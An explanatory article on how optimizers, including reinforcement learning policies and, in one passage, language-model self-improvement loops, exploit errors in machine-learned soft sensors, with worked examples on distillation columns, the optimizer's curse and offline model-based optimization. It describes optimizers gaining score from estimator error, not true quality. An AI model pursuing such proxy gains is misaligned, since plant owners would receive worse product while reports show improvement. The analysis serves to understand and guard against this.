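# Optimizers that exploit errors in machine-learned soft sensors

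## Soft sensors and the optimizers that act on them

A soft sensor is a model that estimates a property of a product from quantities that a plant can measure easily. Engineers also call it an inferential estimator, and the semiconductor industry calls its version virtual metrology. The property, or quality variable, might be the impurity of a distilled chemical, the viscosity of a polymer or the thickness of a film on a silicon wafer. Plants use the estimates to monitor and control production. An optimizer, meaning any procedure that chooses operating conditions to improve a score, adjusts flows, pressures or heating rates to improve the estimated quality.

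A soft sensor's estimate can improve because the product has improved, or because the plant has moved to conditions where the model's error makes the product look better than it is. The second kind of gain is exploitation. It requires no intent, because an optimizer that compares only estimates accepts both kinds of gain.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Analysis on Machine Learning Approaches for Interpretable and Stable Soft Sensors*, trace the idea of controlling a process through secondary measurements to work by Weber and Brosilow in 1972, and date the term "soft sensor" to the mid-1980s. The approach is useful because some properties are measured much more slowly than others. Instruments for temperature, pressure, level and flow deliver a reading every few seconds, but measuring composition or viscosity usually means drawing a sample and analysing it in a laboratory,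 perhaps once every 30 minutes (*The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice*, 2022). Many plants sample less often, and *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) gives once per eight-hour shift or once a day as the norm. The result then takes hours or even days to come back (*Data Quality Over Quantity*, 2022), while a disturbance can spoil the product within minutes (*Semi-supervised Learning for Data-driven Soft-sensing of Biological and Chemical Processes*, 2021).

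*Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in chip factories, which typically measure only a sample of their wafers, so most wafers leave a process step with no direct measurement. Battery makers want soft sensors for electrodes, and *Opportunities for real-time process control of electrode properties in lithium-ion battery manufacturing* (2025) adds that the estimates must be fast as well as accurate, because slow estimates limit the speed of control.

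A distillation column gives the simplest example. In Control Global's *Inferential measurements are the future*, the simulation specialist José María Ferrer explains that at a pressure of 10 kg/cm², pure propane boils at 30 °C and pure isobutane at 70 °C. If a mixture of the two boils at 50 °C at that pressure on a tray (one of the column's stages), the temperature determines its composition, and a short formula in the control system can calculate the percentage of each component from temperature and pressure. The formula no longer works for mixtures with more components, and one of Ferrer's alternatives is a machine-learned soft sensor.

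### Building one

Lawrence and colleagues describe an industrial routine that starts with choosing the soft sensor's inputs. Process engineers identify the measurements they know influence the quality variable. Where that knowledge is missing, the team selects inputs with a statistical method such as LASSO, a regression that shrinks the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero.

Next the team pairs past inputs with past laboratory values. Each laboratory value describes the plant at the moment someone drew the sample, so a wrong timestamp pairs a correct measurement with the wrong state of the plant, though this may matter little at a true steady state. The team commonly discards every row of sensor data without a matching laboratory value. With one sample per shift, that leaves about 1,100 usable examples a year, whereas a thermometer recorded every five seconds produces over six million readings.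 The team usually discards rows with outliers or missing values too, a practice that Lawrence and colleagues concede may not be theoretically rigorous. Some of those outliers are probably genuine records of unusual operation, and discarding them prevents the model from learning about it.

Engineers then fit a model, usually trying a linear one first. Partial least squares, the standard choice, combines many correlated inputs into a few weighted sums, chosen to vary strongly together with the quality variable, and fits a linear relation to those sums. *Automated feature-region selection for soft-sensor development from spectral-like measurements* (2026) still builds on this method for spectra with many overlapping channels. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of adjustable non-linear functions and can follow curved relations that a linear model misses. A Gaussian process estimates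 the quality variable at a new point mainly from the laboratory values recorded at nearby points. It also supplies a variance, which grows as the nearest records get further away.

Research on soft sensors has diverged from industrial practice. Lawrence and colleagues sort 534 publications from 2015 to 2023 by method. Of these, 87 concern deep neural networks and 13 report industrial use, but none of the 13 concerns a deep neural network. Lawrence and colleagues warn that companies may not publish what they run.

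Engineers validate a soft sensor twice before using it as a measuring device in a control loop. The first validation is offline. They fit the model on part of the historical data and compare its estimates with laboratory values from the rest, usually by root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error. If the result is satisfactory, they install the soft sensor in the plant's control system and monitor for some time whether it follows new laboratory values.

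A soft sensor still needs upkeep. *Data Quality Over Quantity* observes that soft sensors often fail to provide lasting value after commissioning, partly because feedstock drifts and equipment fouls. Some teams retrain the model. Sun, Brigman and colleagues (2025) did this in *Data-Driven Soft Sensors for Process Industries*, using later measurements from a delayed coker, a refinery unit that cracks heavy residues. The more popular remedy is a bias update, in which the control system adds a constant to the estimate so that it agrees with recent laboratory values. The constant shifts every estimate by the same amount, so the ranking of operating points does not change.

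### One cycle of the loop

A few symbols make the rest easier to follow.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the distillation example |
|---|---|---|
| x | inputs to the soft sensor | tray temperature |
| u | manipulated variables, which the controller sets directly | column pressure |
| y | true quality | isobutane in the liquid, in percent |
| ŷ = f(x) | the soft sensor's estimate of y | isobutane computed from temperature |
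| e = ŷ − y | estimator error | estimated minus true isobutane |

Some manipulated variables may also appear among the inputs x. The definition of e gives ŷ = y + e, and therefore, for any move the optimizer makes,

Δŷ = Δy + Δe.

The optimizer receives the left-hand side, but the plant's owner wants Δy. Exploitation is the part of the apparent improvement that comes from Δe. Errors that make the result look better than it is are negative when a low value is good, as with impurity, and positive when a high value is good, as with yield.

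Suppose isobutane is the impurity and a crude soft sensor interpolates linearly between the two boiling points at 10 kg/cm², so that ŷ = (T − 30)/0.4. The tray is at 34 °C, which gives an estimate of 10%, and suppose this is correct. The optimizer then moves u by lowering the column pressure. Liquids boil at lower temperatures under lower pressure, so the tray settles at 32 °C, and the estimate falls to (32 − 30)/0.4, or 5%. If the composition has not changed, y is still 10%, and e has gone from 0 to −5 percentage points. The optimizer's score nevertheless improves as if the impurity had halved, so on the next cycle it has reason to lower the pressure again.

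This example is invented except for the boiling points. A competent engineer would avoid the error, because Ferrer's formula takes pressure as an input. But a learned estimator's formula comes from data, and if the pressure hardly changed during the years on record, the model had little chance to learn how to correct for it.

A laboratory result would expose the error at once, but results are infrequent. A controller that acts every 15 minutes makes 32 moves between two samples taken an eight-hour shift apart, and more before the second result comes back.

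### Kinds of optimizer

Set-point optimizers work on the slowest time scale. They search for the steady operating conditions with the best economic result, typically the least energy or the most product within specification, and give these to the plant's ordinary controllers as targets. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*, from November 2026, describes their use at the chemical company Evonik's German and Belgian sites. Models built from more than a million pre-calculated simulations recommend operating conditions within seconds, and operators review the recommendations before acting. In a before-and-after comparison, daily steam use in one distillation process fell by 6% on average after Evonik introduced its dashboard, with the product still within specification. The models combine learned parts with thermodynamics and kinetics, so they are better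 protected against exploitable errors than a purely learned estimator would be. Evonik is also working on sending the results to the control system automatically, which could remove the operators' review.

Predictive controllers act faster. Model predictive control uses a process model to plan a series of moves over a limited horizon, makes the first move, then takes new measurements and plans again. Run-to-run control, a related method used in chip factories, adjusts the recipe between wafers or batches. Both need a value for quality when they make each decision. Analyzer results describe the product as it was many minutes ago, and Ferrer compares steering by them to driving while looking at the road behind. Ferrer calls a good inferential sensor critical for predictive control. Virtual metrology has the same role in run-to-run control, where its estimates can replace missing wafer measurements.

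A reinforcement learning policy is a rule that maps the state of the plant to a control action. A training procedure adjusts the rule by trial, on the plant or (far more often) on a simulation of it, to raise the total reward over time. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with predictive control, which solves an optimization problem with an explicit model. A soft sensor can supply the values used to calculate the reward. *HOFLON* (2025) rewards a simulated paper-machine controller for bringing the paper's weight, ash content and moisture close to their targets, and penalizes abrupt moves. If estimates supplied those three values, the same formula would reward the controller for bringing the estimates close to the targets. Good measures of weld quality, such as depth, are hard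 to use as a reward, so *Reinforcement Learning on Reconfigurable Hardware* (2025) rewards its laser-welding policy based on a light sensor's signal instead.

Paz Ramos and Busboom (2025), in *Systematic Review of Reinforcement Learning in Process Industries*, found that most such policies were still confined to simulation. One exception is described in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), sponsored by the equipment supplier Yokogawa, which reports that a policy has run a butadiene purification column in Japan for more than four years. The policy was trained on a simulator, operators vetted its recommendations for six months, and rule-based limits and the existing alarms stayed in place. Steam use fell by about 40% compared with manual control. The article shows that a learned policy can run a column for years, but it mentions no soft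 sensor in the reward, so it provides little evidence about policies whose reward is an estimate.

### Two faults that resemble exploitation

In the distillation example, every instrument worked. The thermometer correctly read 32 °C, and the error was in f, which estimates composition from temperature. In tampering, the reading itself is false. An optimizer would be tampering if one of its valves happened to spray coolant onto the thermometer and it benefited from the lower reading. Instruments can also go wrong without an optimizer. Ferrer describes a 230-tray column in Belgium whose temperatures did not match his simulation. He climbed the 110-metre column, measured the temperature of its metal wall every five metres, and concluded that all the plant's temperature sensors were off by 4 °C. An offset of that size would shift the estimate from the crude soft sensor above by ten percentage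 points. Recalibration fixes this sort of fault but does not prevent exploitation, which can occur even with perfect instruments.

The other related problem is error in the model of how the plant changes over time. A predictive controller needs this model, g, to forecast the next readings, g(x, u), from the present readings x and the planned move u. Engineers call errors in g plant-model mismatch, and a policy trained in a simulator can learn to exploit them. But errors in g show up quickly. If the controller forecasts 33 °C and the thermometer reads 35 °C a few minutes later, the next plan can start from the measured value. Errors in f don't show up this way because the plant has no fast measurement of y to compare with ŷ.

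Errors in the process model g and the soft sensor f also need different remedies. Bloor and colleagues describe a two-stage method in which a policy trains first on an approximate model and then on the true process, which addresses errors in g by letting the policy adapt to the real dynamics. If the reward in the second stage is still the soft sensor's estimate ŷ, the errors in f remain, and the policy can now find them on the real plant.

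### What held-out accuracy measures

A low error on held-out historical data is good evidence that a soft sensor is accurate under the operating conditions in that data. Operators and older controllers chose those conditions, mostly by keeping the plant near familiar settings. Once the optimizer takes over, the inputs come from wherever its search leads, and it favours points where the estimated value is desirable, including points where it looks desirable because of an error. Cao and colleagues note that many soft sensors assume the same distribution of data in training and in use, and that this assumption often fails in practice even without an optimizer.

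Choi and colleagues show how much a soft sensor's error can grow after testing. They fitted models to the earliest quarter of two series of etched wafers and tested them on later ones. On the first series, a linear model had a root mean squared error of 0.17 on the test wafers and 1.30 on the wafers that followed. On the second series, the error barely changed, from 1.09 to 1.14. Drift in the process and equipment caused the increase, with no optimizer involved, and the test errors did not indicate which series the model would fail on. Their own method, which corrects itself after each wafer, held the error on the first series to 0.21. However, it received the true measurement of every wafer immediately after estimating it, which a factory that measures only a sample of its wafers cannot supply.

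An optimizer can do damage without leaving the range of the recorded data. Suppose a soft sensor for impurity errs by 0.1 percentage points in 99% of the recorded hours, but reads one point too low in the remaining 1%, under a rare combination of settings. Its root mean squared error over the record is 0.14 points, which most teams would accept. If an optimizer finds the rare combination and keeps the plant there, the error is one point in every hour, about seven times the root mean squared error.

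## Why the best-looking operating point tends to be overestimated

An optimizer can exploit a soft sensor's ordinary errors, even when they average zero and the sensor has no rare fault. If the sensor estimates yield, a positive error makes an operating point look better than it is. An optimizer that compares many points and keeps the one with the highest estimate tends to keep a point whose error is positive.

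Suppose the optimizer compares n operating points. Each has a true yield y and an estimate ŷ = y + e, and at every point the error e averages zero, whatever the true yield. Let w be the point with the highest estimate and b the point with the highest true yield. Then ŷ_w ≥ ŷ_b, because w won the comparison, and y_w ≤ y_b, because b is truly the best. Subtracting one from the other gives

e_w = ŷ_w − y_w ≥ ŷ_b − y_b = e_b.

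Let b be the operating point with the highest true yield, and let e_b be the soft sensor's error there, meaning predicted yield minus true yield. The errors don't affect which point is b, so if the error at each point averages zero, e_b does too. The optimizer picks the point with the highest predicted yield. That point's predicted yield is at least as high as b's, and its true yield is no higher than b's, so its error is at least e_b and averages at least zero. The average is above zero whenever the errors have some chance of making the optimizer pick a worse point than b.

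### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, which they wrote for decision analysts, who rank projects by estimated value. They showed that anyone who chooses projects by these estimates and takes them at face value should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. They suspected that this contributes to managers' scepticism about analysts' results. Other fields call the same effect the winner's curse.

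The simplest case in Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) has three alternatives with equal true values. If the errors are independent and normal, the highest of the three estimates exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations of the error on average. The overestimate shrinks when the true values differ, because the errors then change the choice less often. It is 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and the best alternative is then chosen 73% of the time. It is 0.21 when they are two standard deviations apart. The 2006 paper understated these two figures as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a fault in the simulation, which a reader noticed and Smith and Winkler fixed in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). The size of the overestimate matters for a plant that already runs well, because the true yield usually changes little around a good operating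 point, so the candidates there are nearly tied.

The overstatement also grows with the number of candidates. When all true values are equal, it is 0.56 standard deviations for two candidates and 1.74 for fifteen (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022, *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*). For 100 it is 2.51, and for 10,000 it is 3.85. A numerical optimizer can easily evaluate 10,000 settings, but these are not 10,000 independent candidates. Two settings a tenth of a degree apart have almost the same error, so a fine grid adds much less overstatement than its size suggests.

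Most textbook examples of the optimizer's curse involve random noise, which repeated measurements would average out. But part of a soft sensor's error comes from the model f itself. Because f returns the same estimate whenever the plant returns to the same inputs, repeating the estimate doesn't reduce that error.

### How much of the apparent gain is real

If true yields and errors are independent and normal, a short formula gives the average true yield behind any estimate. Measure everything as a difference from the average operating point, and let σ_y and σ_e be the standard deviations of true yield and error. Then

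average true value = s × ŷ, with s = σ_y² / (σ_y² + σ_e²).

The true share s is the variance of the true values divided by the total variance of the estimates. The optimizer chooses by ŷ alone, so the formula applies to the winner as well. The highest of 100 independent standard normal values averages 2.51, which gives these figures for 100 candidates with σ_y = 1:

| Error deviation σ_e | True share s | Winner's average estimate | Winner's average true value | Average overstatement |
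|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

A soft sensor whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point of yield predicts a gain of 3.55 points at the selected operating point, but the plant gains only 1.77. The selection is still worthwhile, because a random pick would gain nothing on average. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the predicted gain rises to 5.61 points, but the actual gain is smaller than with the first sensor. A team that compared the two sensors by their predicted gains would therefore choose the worse one.

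*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same overstatement for language models that keep the best-measured of several proposed changes. It also treats a case closer to everyday control, in which the loop considers a single proposal and accepts it if it appears to be an improvement. Suppose a move truly lowers the yield by one point, and the estimated change has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The optimizer accepts about 16% of such moves. The error in those averages 1.53 points, so they appear to gain about half a point while each actually lowers the yield by a full point. Small, cautious steps therefore do not remove the selection effect as long as the optimizer uses only the estimate to choose which steps to keep.

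Vilkkumaa and Liesiö measured this effect in 5,610 highway contracts that California's transport department awarded between 2000 and 2014, mostly to the lowest bidder. The department paid $2.77 billion more than the winning bids. The researchers attribute 67% of this overrun to choosing the lowest bid (95% confidence interval 49% to 82%) and 24% to bids that were too low in general. They separated the two effects using 131 contracts with only one bidder, where there was nothing to select from. This assumes that lone bidders underestimate costs as much as competing ones do, which is debatable because competition gives contractors a reason to bid low.

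### Errors that differ between regions

So far we have assumed that the error has the same standard deviation at every candidate operating point. But some conditions appear thousands of times in a plant's records and others hardly at all, and the error is usually larger where there is little data.

Suppose 100 candidates all have a true value of zero. Fifty lie in a well-sampled region, where the soft sensor's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, and fifty lie in a poorly sampled region, where the standard deviation is 1. The highest of 50 standard normal values averages 2.25, so the best estimate averages 0.45 in the well-sampled region and 2.25 in the poorly sampled one. The chance that the highest estimate overall comes from the well-sampled region is below one in a million. A search over the whole range therefore almost always picks a point where the soft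 sensor is least accurate, and it reports an average gain of 2.25 that does not exist.

The held-out error again gives little warning, because 95% of the held-out rows come from the well-sampled region and the root mean squared error is therefore only about 0.30.

Correcting the average error does not help and can make the choice worse. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö construct a case with ten alternatives whose true values vary widely (standard deviation 4) and whose estimates have an error standard deviation of 1 but are two units too high on average. Ten other alternatives vary less in true value (standard deviation 1), and their estimates are nearly unbiased but have an error standard deviation of 10. The best alternative is probably one of the accurately estimated ones, but a noisy one usually has the highest estimate. Subtracting each group's average bias lowers the accurate estimates by two units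 and the noisy ones by only 0.1, so a noisy alternative is selected even more often, and the true value of the selected alternative falls by about 0.40. An engineer who applies separate bias updates to different operating regions could end up with a worse operating point for the same reason.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which is to multiply each estimate by its true share before comparing candidates. If the error deviation s is the same for every candidate, this corrects the expected gain but doesn't change the ranking. If s differs, the ranking can change. With σ_y = 1, an estimate of 2.0 in a region where s is 1 shrinks to 1.0, while an estimate of 1.2 in a region where s is 0.2 shrinks only to 1.15 and now ranks higher. The calculation is easy but requires knowing s in each region, which is hard to estimate where there are few laboratory values.

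### What models estimate beyond their data

Outside the recorded range there are no laboratory values at all, and the estimate there depends mostly on the mathematical form of the model.

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. A network of such units computes a function made of linear pieces, and the outermost pieces extend indefinitely. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves, for two-layer networks under an idealized form of training, that the estimate quickly becomes linear along any straight line leading away from the origin. In its experiments, this happened almost immediately outside the training range, across different depths, widths and training settings. The network therefore continues whatever slope it has at the edge of the data.

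Smoother units do not reliably prevent this. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) measured a network built from GELU units, a rounded relative of ReLU, and found that its output grew without limit on both sides, even though a single GELU unit does so on only one side and fades to zero on the other. Networks built from tanh units, which saturate, do tend to a constant far from the data, according to *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022), but that constant may not be a sensible value for the plant.

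Tree ensembles, such as random forests, divide the range of inputs into boxes and assign each box an average of the training values inside it. The outermost boxes extend indefinitely, so the estimate stays flat beyond the data. A Gaussian process commonly has a constant mean and a similarity measure that fades with distance. Far from the data, its estimate returns to that mean, which is usually close to the average laboratory value. How far from the data this happens depends on a length scale that the software fits during training. The estimate from a Gaussian process that includes a linear trend continues along that trend.

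In an invented example of the consequences, a reactor's true yield at temperature T (in °C) is 80 − 0.02(T − 70)² percent, which peaks at 80% at 70 °C. The records cover 40 to 60 °C, but the optimizer may choose temperatures up to 100 °C. Suppose each model fits the records perfectly.

| | Yield at 60 °C | Yield at 100 °C | Where the highest value lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| True yield | 78% | 62% | 70 °C |
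| ReLU network | 78% | 94% | 100 °C, the upper limit |
| Tree ensemble | about 78% | about 78% | a tie from about 60 to 100 °C |
| Gaussian process | 78% | about 71% | slightly above 60 °C |

The ReLU network sends the plant to the upper limit, where its estimate is 32 points too high. A linear regression also sends the plant to a limit, because a linear function over a box-shaped range always has its maximum at a corner. Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization*, remark that optimizers working on learned models commonly end up at the extremes of the permitted region. The plant then runs at the limits that an engineer entered as a precaution.

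With a tree ensemble, the result depends on how the software breaks ties. It may return 61 °C, which is harmless, or 100 °C, where the true yield is 16 points below the estimate. The Gaussian process does best here because the plant already achieves a yield above the mean, so the optimizer gains nothing by going far. That protection weakens once the score includes anything besides quality. If higher temperatures also allowed more throughput, the optimizer could choose 100 °C despite an estimated yield of only 71%, and the true yield there is 62%.

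### Measured gaps between estimate and truth

Researchers have studied this problem most directly as offline model-based optimization. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) describes it as fitting a model to a fixed set of past results, then searching the model for the best input without further access to the true function. A set-point optimizer is in much the same position between two laboratory results.

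Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, tested a plain version of the procedure on seven design tasks. They fitted a neural network to recorded designs, then changed a design step by step in whichever direction raised the network's estimate. They scored 128 of the resulting designs with the benchmark's ground truth. On three tasks, the median design was much worse than the best recorded one: 0.134 against 0.565 for the body shape of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot; 0.509 against 0.884 for another robot, D'Kitty; and 0.092 against 1.0 for the controller of a hopping robot. On the other four, the median design equalled or beat the best recorded one, but in three of those the ground truth was itself a learned model. The three failures are the stronger evidence because the benchmark scores those tasks exactly.

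Trabucco and colleagues' remedy, the conservative objective model, changes the network's training. The procedure repeatedly adjusts recorded designs to increase the network's current estimate, then lowers the estimates for the adjusted designs and raises those for the recorded ones. This raised the median scores on the three failed tasks to 0.519, 0.885 and 0.375, but only D'Kitty's median reached the level of the best recorded design. The headline results look better because they use the best of the 128 designs under the ground truth. Operators who move a plant to a single operating point can't make that second selection, so the median is the fairer guide. The tables contain only true scores, so they show the harm but not the size of the overestimate.

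Shi and colleagues measured the overestimate. They took seven mathematical functions with known minima, drew ten data sets of 1,000 noisy points from each, fitted three kinds of model, and used a solver to find the exact minimum of each model. Lower values are better in these tests, so a negative error makes a point look better than it is. For four of the functions, the table gives the average true value at the chosen point, followed by the average absolute gap between prediction and truth.

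| Function (number of inputs) | True value at best recorded point | Linear regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaks (2) | −4.95 | 0.00; gap 2.98 | −6.03; gap 0.76 | −6.30; gap 0.79 |
| Powell (4) | 110 | 30,014; gap 31,967 | 689; gap 1,105 | 9,026; gap 11,487 |
| Quintic (5) | 236 | 3,941; gap 7,804 | 196; gap 475 | 5,069; gap 7,451 |
| Qing (8) | 54 | 1,781; gap 2,931 | 236; gap 329 | 2,226; gap 2,589 |

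On the Powell function, the solver using a neural network chose points about 80 times worse than the best recorded one. The gap between the predicted and true values at those points was larger than the true value, and since the function is never negative, the networks were almost certainly predicting negative values. The gap for random forests was about a tenth as large, as expected from a model whose predictions stay flat outside its data. The two kinds of model were about equally accurate on held-out points, with random forests explaining 36% of the variation and neural networks 39%, so the usual accuracy test would not have distinguished them.

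The Peaks function is the exception. It has only two inputs, and Shi and colleagues had centred their samples on the true minimum, so the data were dense around the point the solver had to find. The random forests and the neural networks both led to points better than any recorded one. When they repeated the test without the samples around the minimum, the neural networks' gap rose from 0.79 to 5.15, and the points the networks led to (−0.99 on average) were worse than the best recorded one (−1.91). Plant operators who want to improve on past results are usually in this second situation, because they have little data from the region they have not yet tried.

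Shi and colleagues used noisier data than most plants produce. They added noise with as much variance as the function, so even a perfect model could have explained only about half of the variation in the held-out data. A soft sensor fitted to cleaner records should have smaller gaps. The experiments also let the solver search the entire input range, and adding limits drawn from the training data reduced the gaps considerably.

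Later work takes the overestimate as given. *ROOT* (2025) names erratic predictions outside the data as the main problem with optimizing a fitted model directly, and *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) lists more than half a dozen families of methods that try to limit the overestimate, including conservative training in the style of Trabucco and colleagues. *Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) uses a small test function that illustrates why this is difficult. The training data cover inputs from −1.5 to 1.5. The true value is about 1.4 at the upper edge, rises to about 1.7 at an input of 1.8, then drops to about 0.4 at 2.6. An optimistic model predicts values above the target across much of the outer region, including parts where the true value is below it. Forbidding every move beyond the data would avoid the drop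 but also give up the improvement just past the edge.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) measured this overestimation outside engineering, by simulating the assignment of refugees to cities. The simulated data closely matched a real programme, but no assignment could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. The paper then applied a published method, which fits a model of employment, uses it to choose assignments, and calculates the benefit from model estimates. The calculated gain was about 60%. Published estimates for real programmes range from 22% to 75%. The simulation proves that the usual calculation can produce a figure of that size when there is no gain. It does not prove the published estimates false, and one of the teams responded by confirming gains with a method that does not rely on a model's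 predictions.

Bastani and colleagues also go further than Smith and Winkler, who analyse unbiased estimates. They show that the curse persists when two models have the same systematic error, even if one is fitted to half the data and used to choose, and the other is fitted to the remaining half and used to evaluate. Splitting the data this way only keeps the second model from sharing the first one's random errors. A linear model of a curved process has a systematic error however much data it receives. Flexible models have one too, because their training includes regularization, a penalty that keeps the fit from following noise and pulls estimates towards zero where data are sparse. The resulting bias can be small and stable across the historical data but large on the decisions the optimizer prefers.

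## How control breaks the correlations a soft sensor relies on

The calculations so far used a fixed estimator error for each operating point. In a real plant, the same readings can accompany different product qualities, because the readings also depend on how the plant reached its present state. A soft sensor's training data show which readings accompanied good quality while operators and older controllers ran the process. If an optimizer produces the same readings in a different way, the quality may not be good.

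Engineers accept indirect evidence because direct evidence is often too weak to measure. For a mixture of two components at constant pressure, the product's composition can be calculated exactly from the temperature at the end of a distillation column, but that temperature hardly varies. In *A New Class of Model-Based Static Estimators* (2013), Ghadrdan, Grimholt and Skogestad calculate that water containing 0.01% methanol boils at about 99.9965 °C, so a thermometer error of more than 0.0035 °C makes the reading useless. Temperatures further inside the column vary more. In a column that Mejdell and Skogestad simulated in *Estimation of Distillation Compositions from Multiple Temperature Measurements Using Partial-Least-Squares Regression* (1991), the end temperatures varied by about 0.4 °C and the interior ones by about 5 °C over the same range of operation. But an interior temperature also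 depends on the feed, the product at the other end and the pressure. It indicates quality only as long as those factors vary as they did in the records used to train the sensor.

### Raising the temperature without removing the impurity

The following illustrative example extends the earlier isobutane case to a fitted estimator and its repair. A column's bottom product contains an impurity that boils at a lower temperature than the product, so a hotter tray normally means a purer product. The pressure was nearly constant while the team collected its data, and a regression gave

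ŷ = 2.0 − 0.2ΔT,

where ŷ is the estimated impurity in percent and ΔT is the tray temperature in °C above its usual value. In the records, operators heated the tray by supplying more steam, which boiled impurity out of the liquid. An optimizer can also raise the pressure. Suppose that 1 bar more raises the boiling temperature by 3 °C at unchanged composition.

| Move | ΔT | Estimated impurity | True impurity | Estimator error |
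|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 °C | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0 |
| More steam | +3 °C | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0 |
| Pressure up by 1 bar | +3 °C | 1.4% | 2.0% | −0.6 points |

The two moves have the same estimated quality. If the score also includes the cost of steam, the pressure move scores better. Higher pressure makes many mixtures harder to separate, so the true impurity in a real column might even rise.

The usual repair is a pressure-compensated temperature, which subtracts the part of the temperature change that pressure explains:

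ŷ = 2.0 − 0.2(ΔT − 3ΔP),

with ΔP the pressure change in bar. The pressure move now leaves the estimate at 2.0%. The factor of 3 comes from physical data on how the mixture boils, or from a test on the plant. If an engineer enters 2.7 by mistake, the estimate still falls by 0.06 points per bar, a tenth of the original error.

If the team instead adds pressure as an input and lets the regression find the correction, the estimate can be far off when pressure barely varies in the data. Multiplying out the formula gives 2.0 − 0.2ΔT + 0.6ΔP, so the correct pressure coefficient is 0.6. Suppose the team has 1,100 laboratory values with random errors of 0.1 points, but the pressure varied with a standard deviation of only 0.01 bar. The standard error of the pressure coefficient is then about 0.1/(√1,100 × 0.01), or 0.3, so the fit could easily return 0.3 or 0.9.

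With a coefficient of 0.3, raising the pressure by 1 bar lowers the estimate to 1.7%. With 0.9, lowering the pressure by 1 bar does the same, because the cooler tray adds 0.6 points and the pressure term subtracts 0.9. The optimizer can therefore exploit an error in either direction. Held-out data would not reveal the error, because at the recorded pressures a coefficient error of 0.3 typically changes the estimate by only 0.003 points. LASSO might drop the pressure input, which would bring back the full error. Deliberately varying the pressure works much better. If the team varies it with a standard deviation of 0.2 bar, 100 laboratory values reduce the coefficient's standard error to 0.05.

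The position of the pressure gauge also matters. Mejdell and Skogestad note that the pressure drop along a column depends on throughput and affects temperatures most near the bottom. Suppose the gauge is at the top and an increase in vapour flow raises the pressure at the lower tray by 0.2 bar. The tray warms by 0.6 °C, the gauge reading stays the same, and the compensated estimate falls by 0.12 points even though the composition hasn't changed. An optimizer whose objective rewards throughput would already be pushing vapour flow up.

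Their simulations show how much pressure can matter. The column had 40 stages and separated two components that boil about 13 °C apart. They used partial least squares to estimate composition from the temperatures of all stages, fitting the model to 32 operating states and repeatedly testing it on states they had left out. With three weighted sums of the temperatures, the estimator explained 94.2% of the variance in composition at constant pressure, but only 75.7% when the pressure varied by up to ±0.1 atm. Adding two more sums raised the figure to 95.5%, which was possible because the training states included the pressure variation.

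A version based on temperature differences worked better, because pressure shifts all temperatures in the column by a similar amount and the differences largely cancel that shift. Mejdell and Skogestad expressed each temperature relative to measured temperatures at the two ends, on a logarithmic scale, and explained 99.9% of the variance with three sums despite the varying pressure. The weakness of this version is that it depends on the reference thermometers. In a test at constant pressure, random errors of 0.2 °C on every thermometer lowered the explained variance to 86.6%. Using the known boiling points of the pure components as references instead gave 97.5%, but fixed references don't compensate for pressure.

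### Learning from a plant that was already under control

A soft sensor's inputs may include the manipulated variables themselves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each unit of extra dirt in the feed raises the impurity by 1 point, and each extra tonne of steam per hour lowers it by 0.5 points. Operators add one tonne of steam for each unit of dirt. In the records, impurity therefore rises by 0.5 points with each extra tonne of steam, so a regression on steam flow gives a coefficient of +0.5. The estimates are accurate as long as the operators keep to their rule. An optimizer that cuts steam by a tonne saves on steam and lowers the estimated impurity by 0.5 points, but it raises the true impurity by 0.5 points.

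Measuring the feed would not necessarily help. If the steam always followed the dirt exactly, many pairs of coefficients would fit the records equally well. If the operators had added two tonnes of steam per unit of dirt, the impurity would have stayed constant and the records would show no connection between steam and quality. The Norwegian energy company Equinor describes the same difficulty in the documentation of an algorithm that estimates a process's gain (the change in output per unit of input) from the records of a controlled plant. Sometimes a unique gain cannot be determined without deliberate changes to the plant, and Equinor suggests reporting a range of possible values instead.

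Manipulated variables can be good inputs to a soft sensor when the relation it learns is the causal one. Funatsu (2016), in *Soft Sensor*, describes a simulated reactor that turns substance A into substance B. A controller uses a soft sensor to search for the change in the inlet concentration of A that brings the estimated concentration of B to its target with the least accumulated squared error. This controller outperformed a conventional feedback controller. Raising the inlet concentration of A causes the reactor to produce more B, and the search covers only a few parameters of one input pattern, so it has few ways to exploit the soft sensor's errors.

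Engineers at Dow treat a change of controller as a reason to rebuild the soft sensor. *Consider Robust Inferential Sensors* (Chemical Processing, 2014), by three of them and a former colleague, lists a new control system, a redesigned unit and a new type of product among the changes after which a sensor will not perform adequately. It also estimates that at least 30% of the inferential sensors in use have to handle conditions 20% outside the range of their development data. An optimizer is a new control system and is likely to increase that share.

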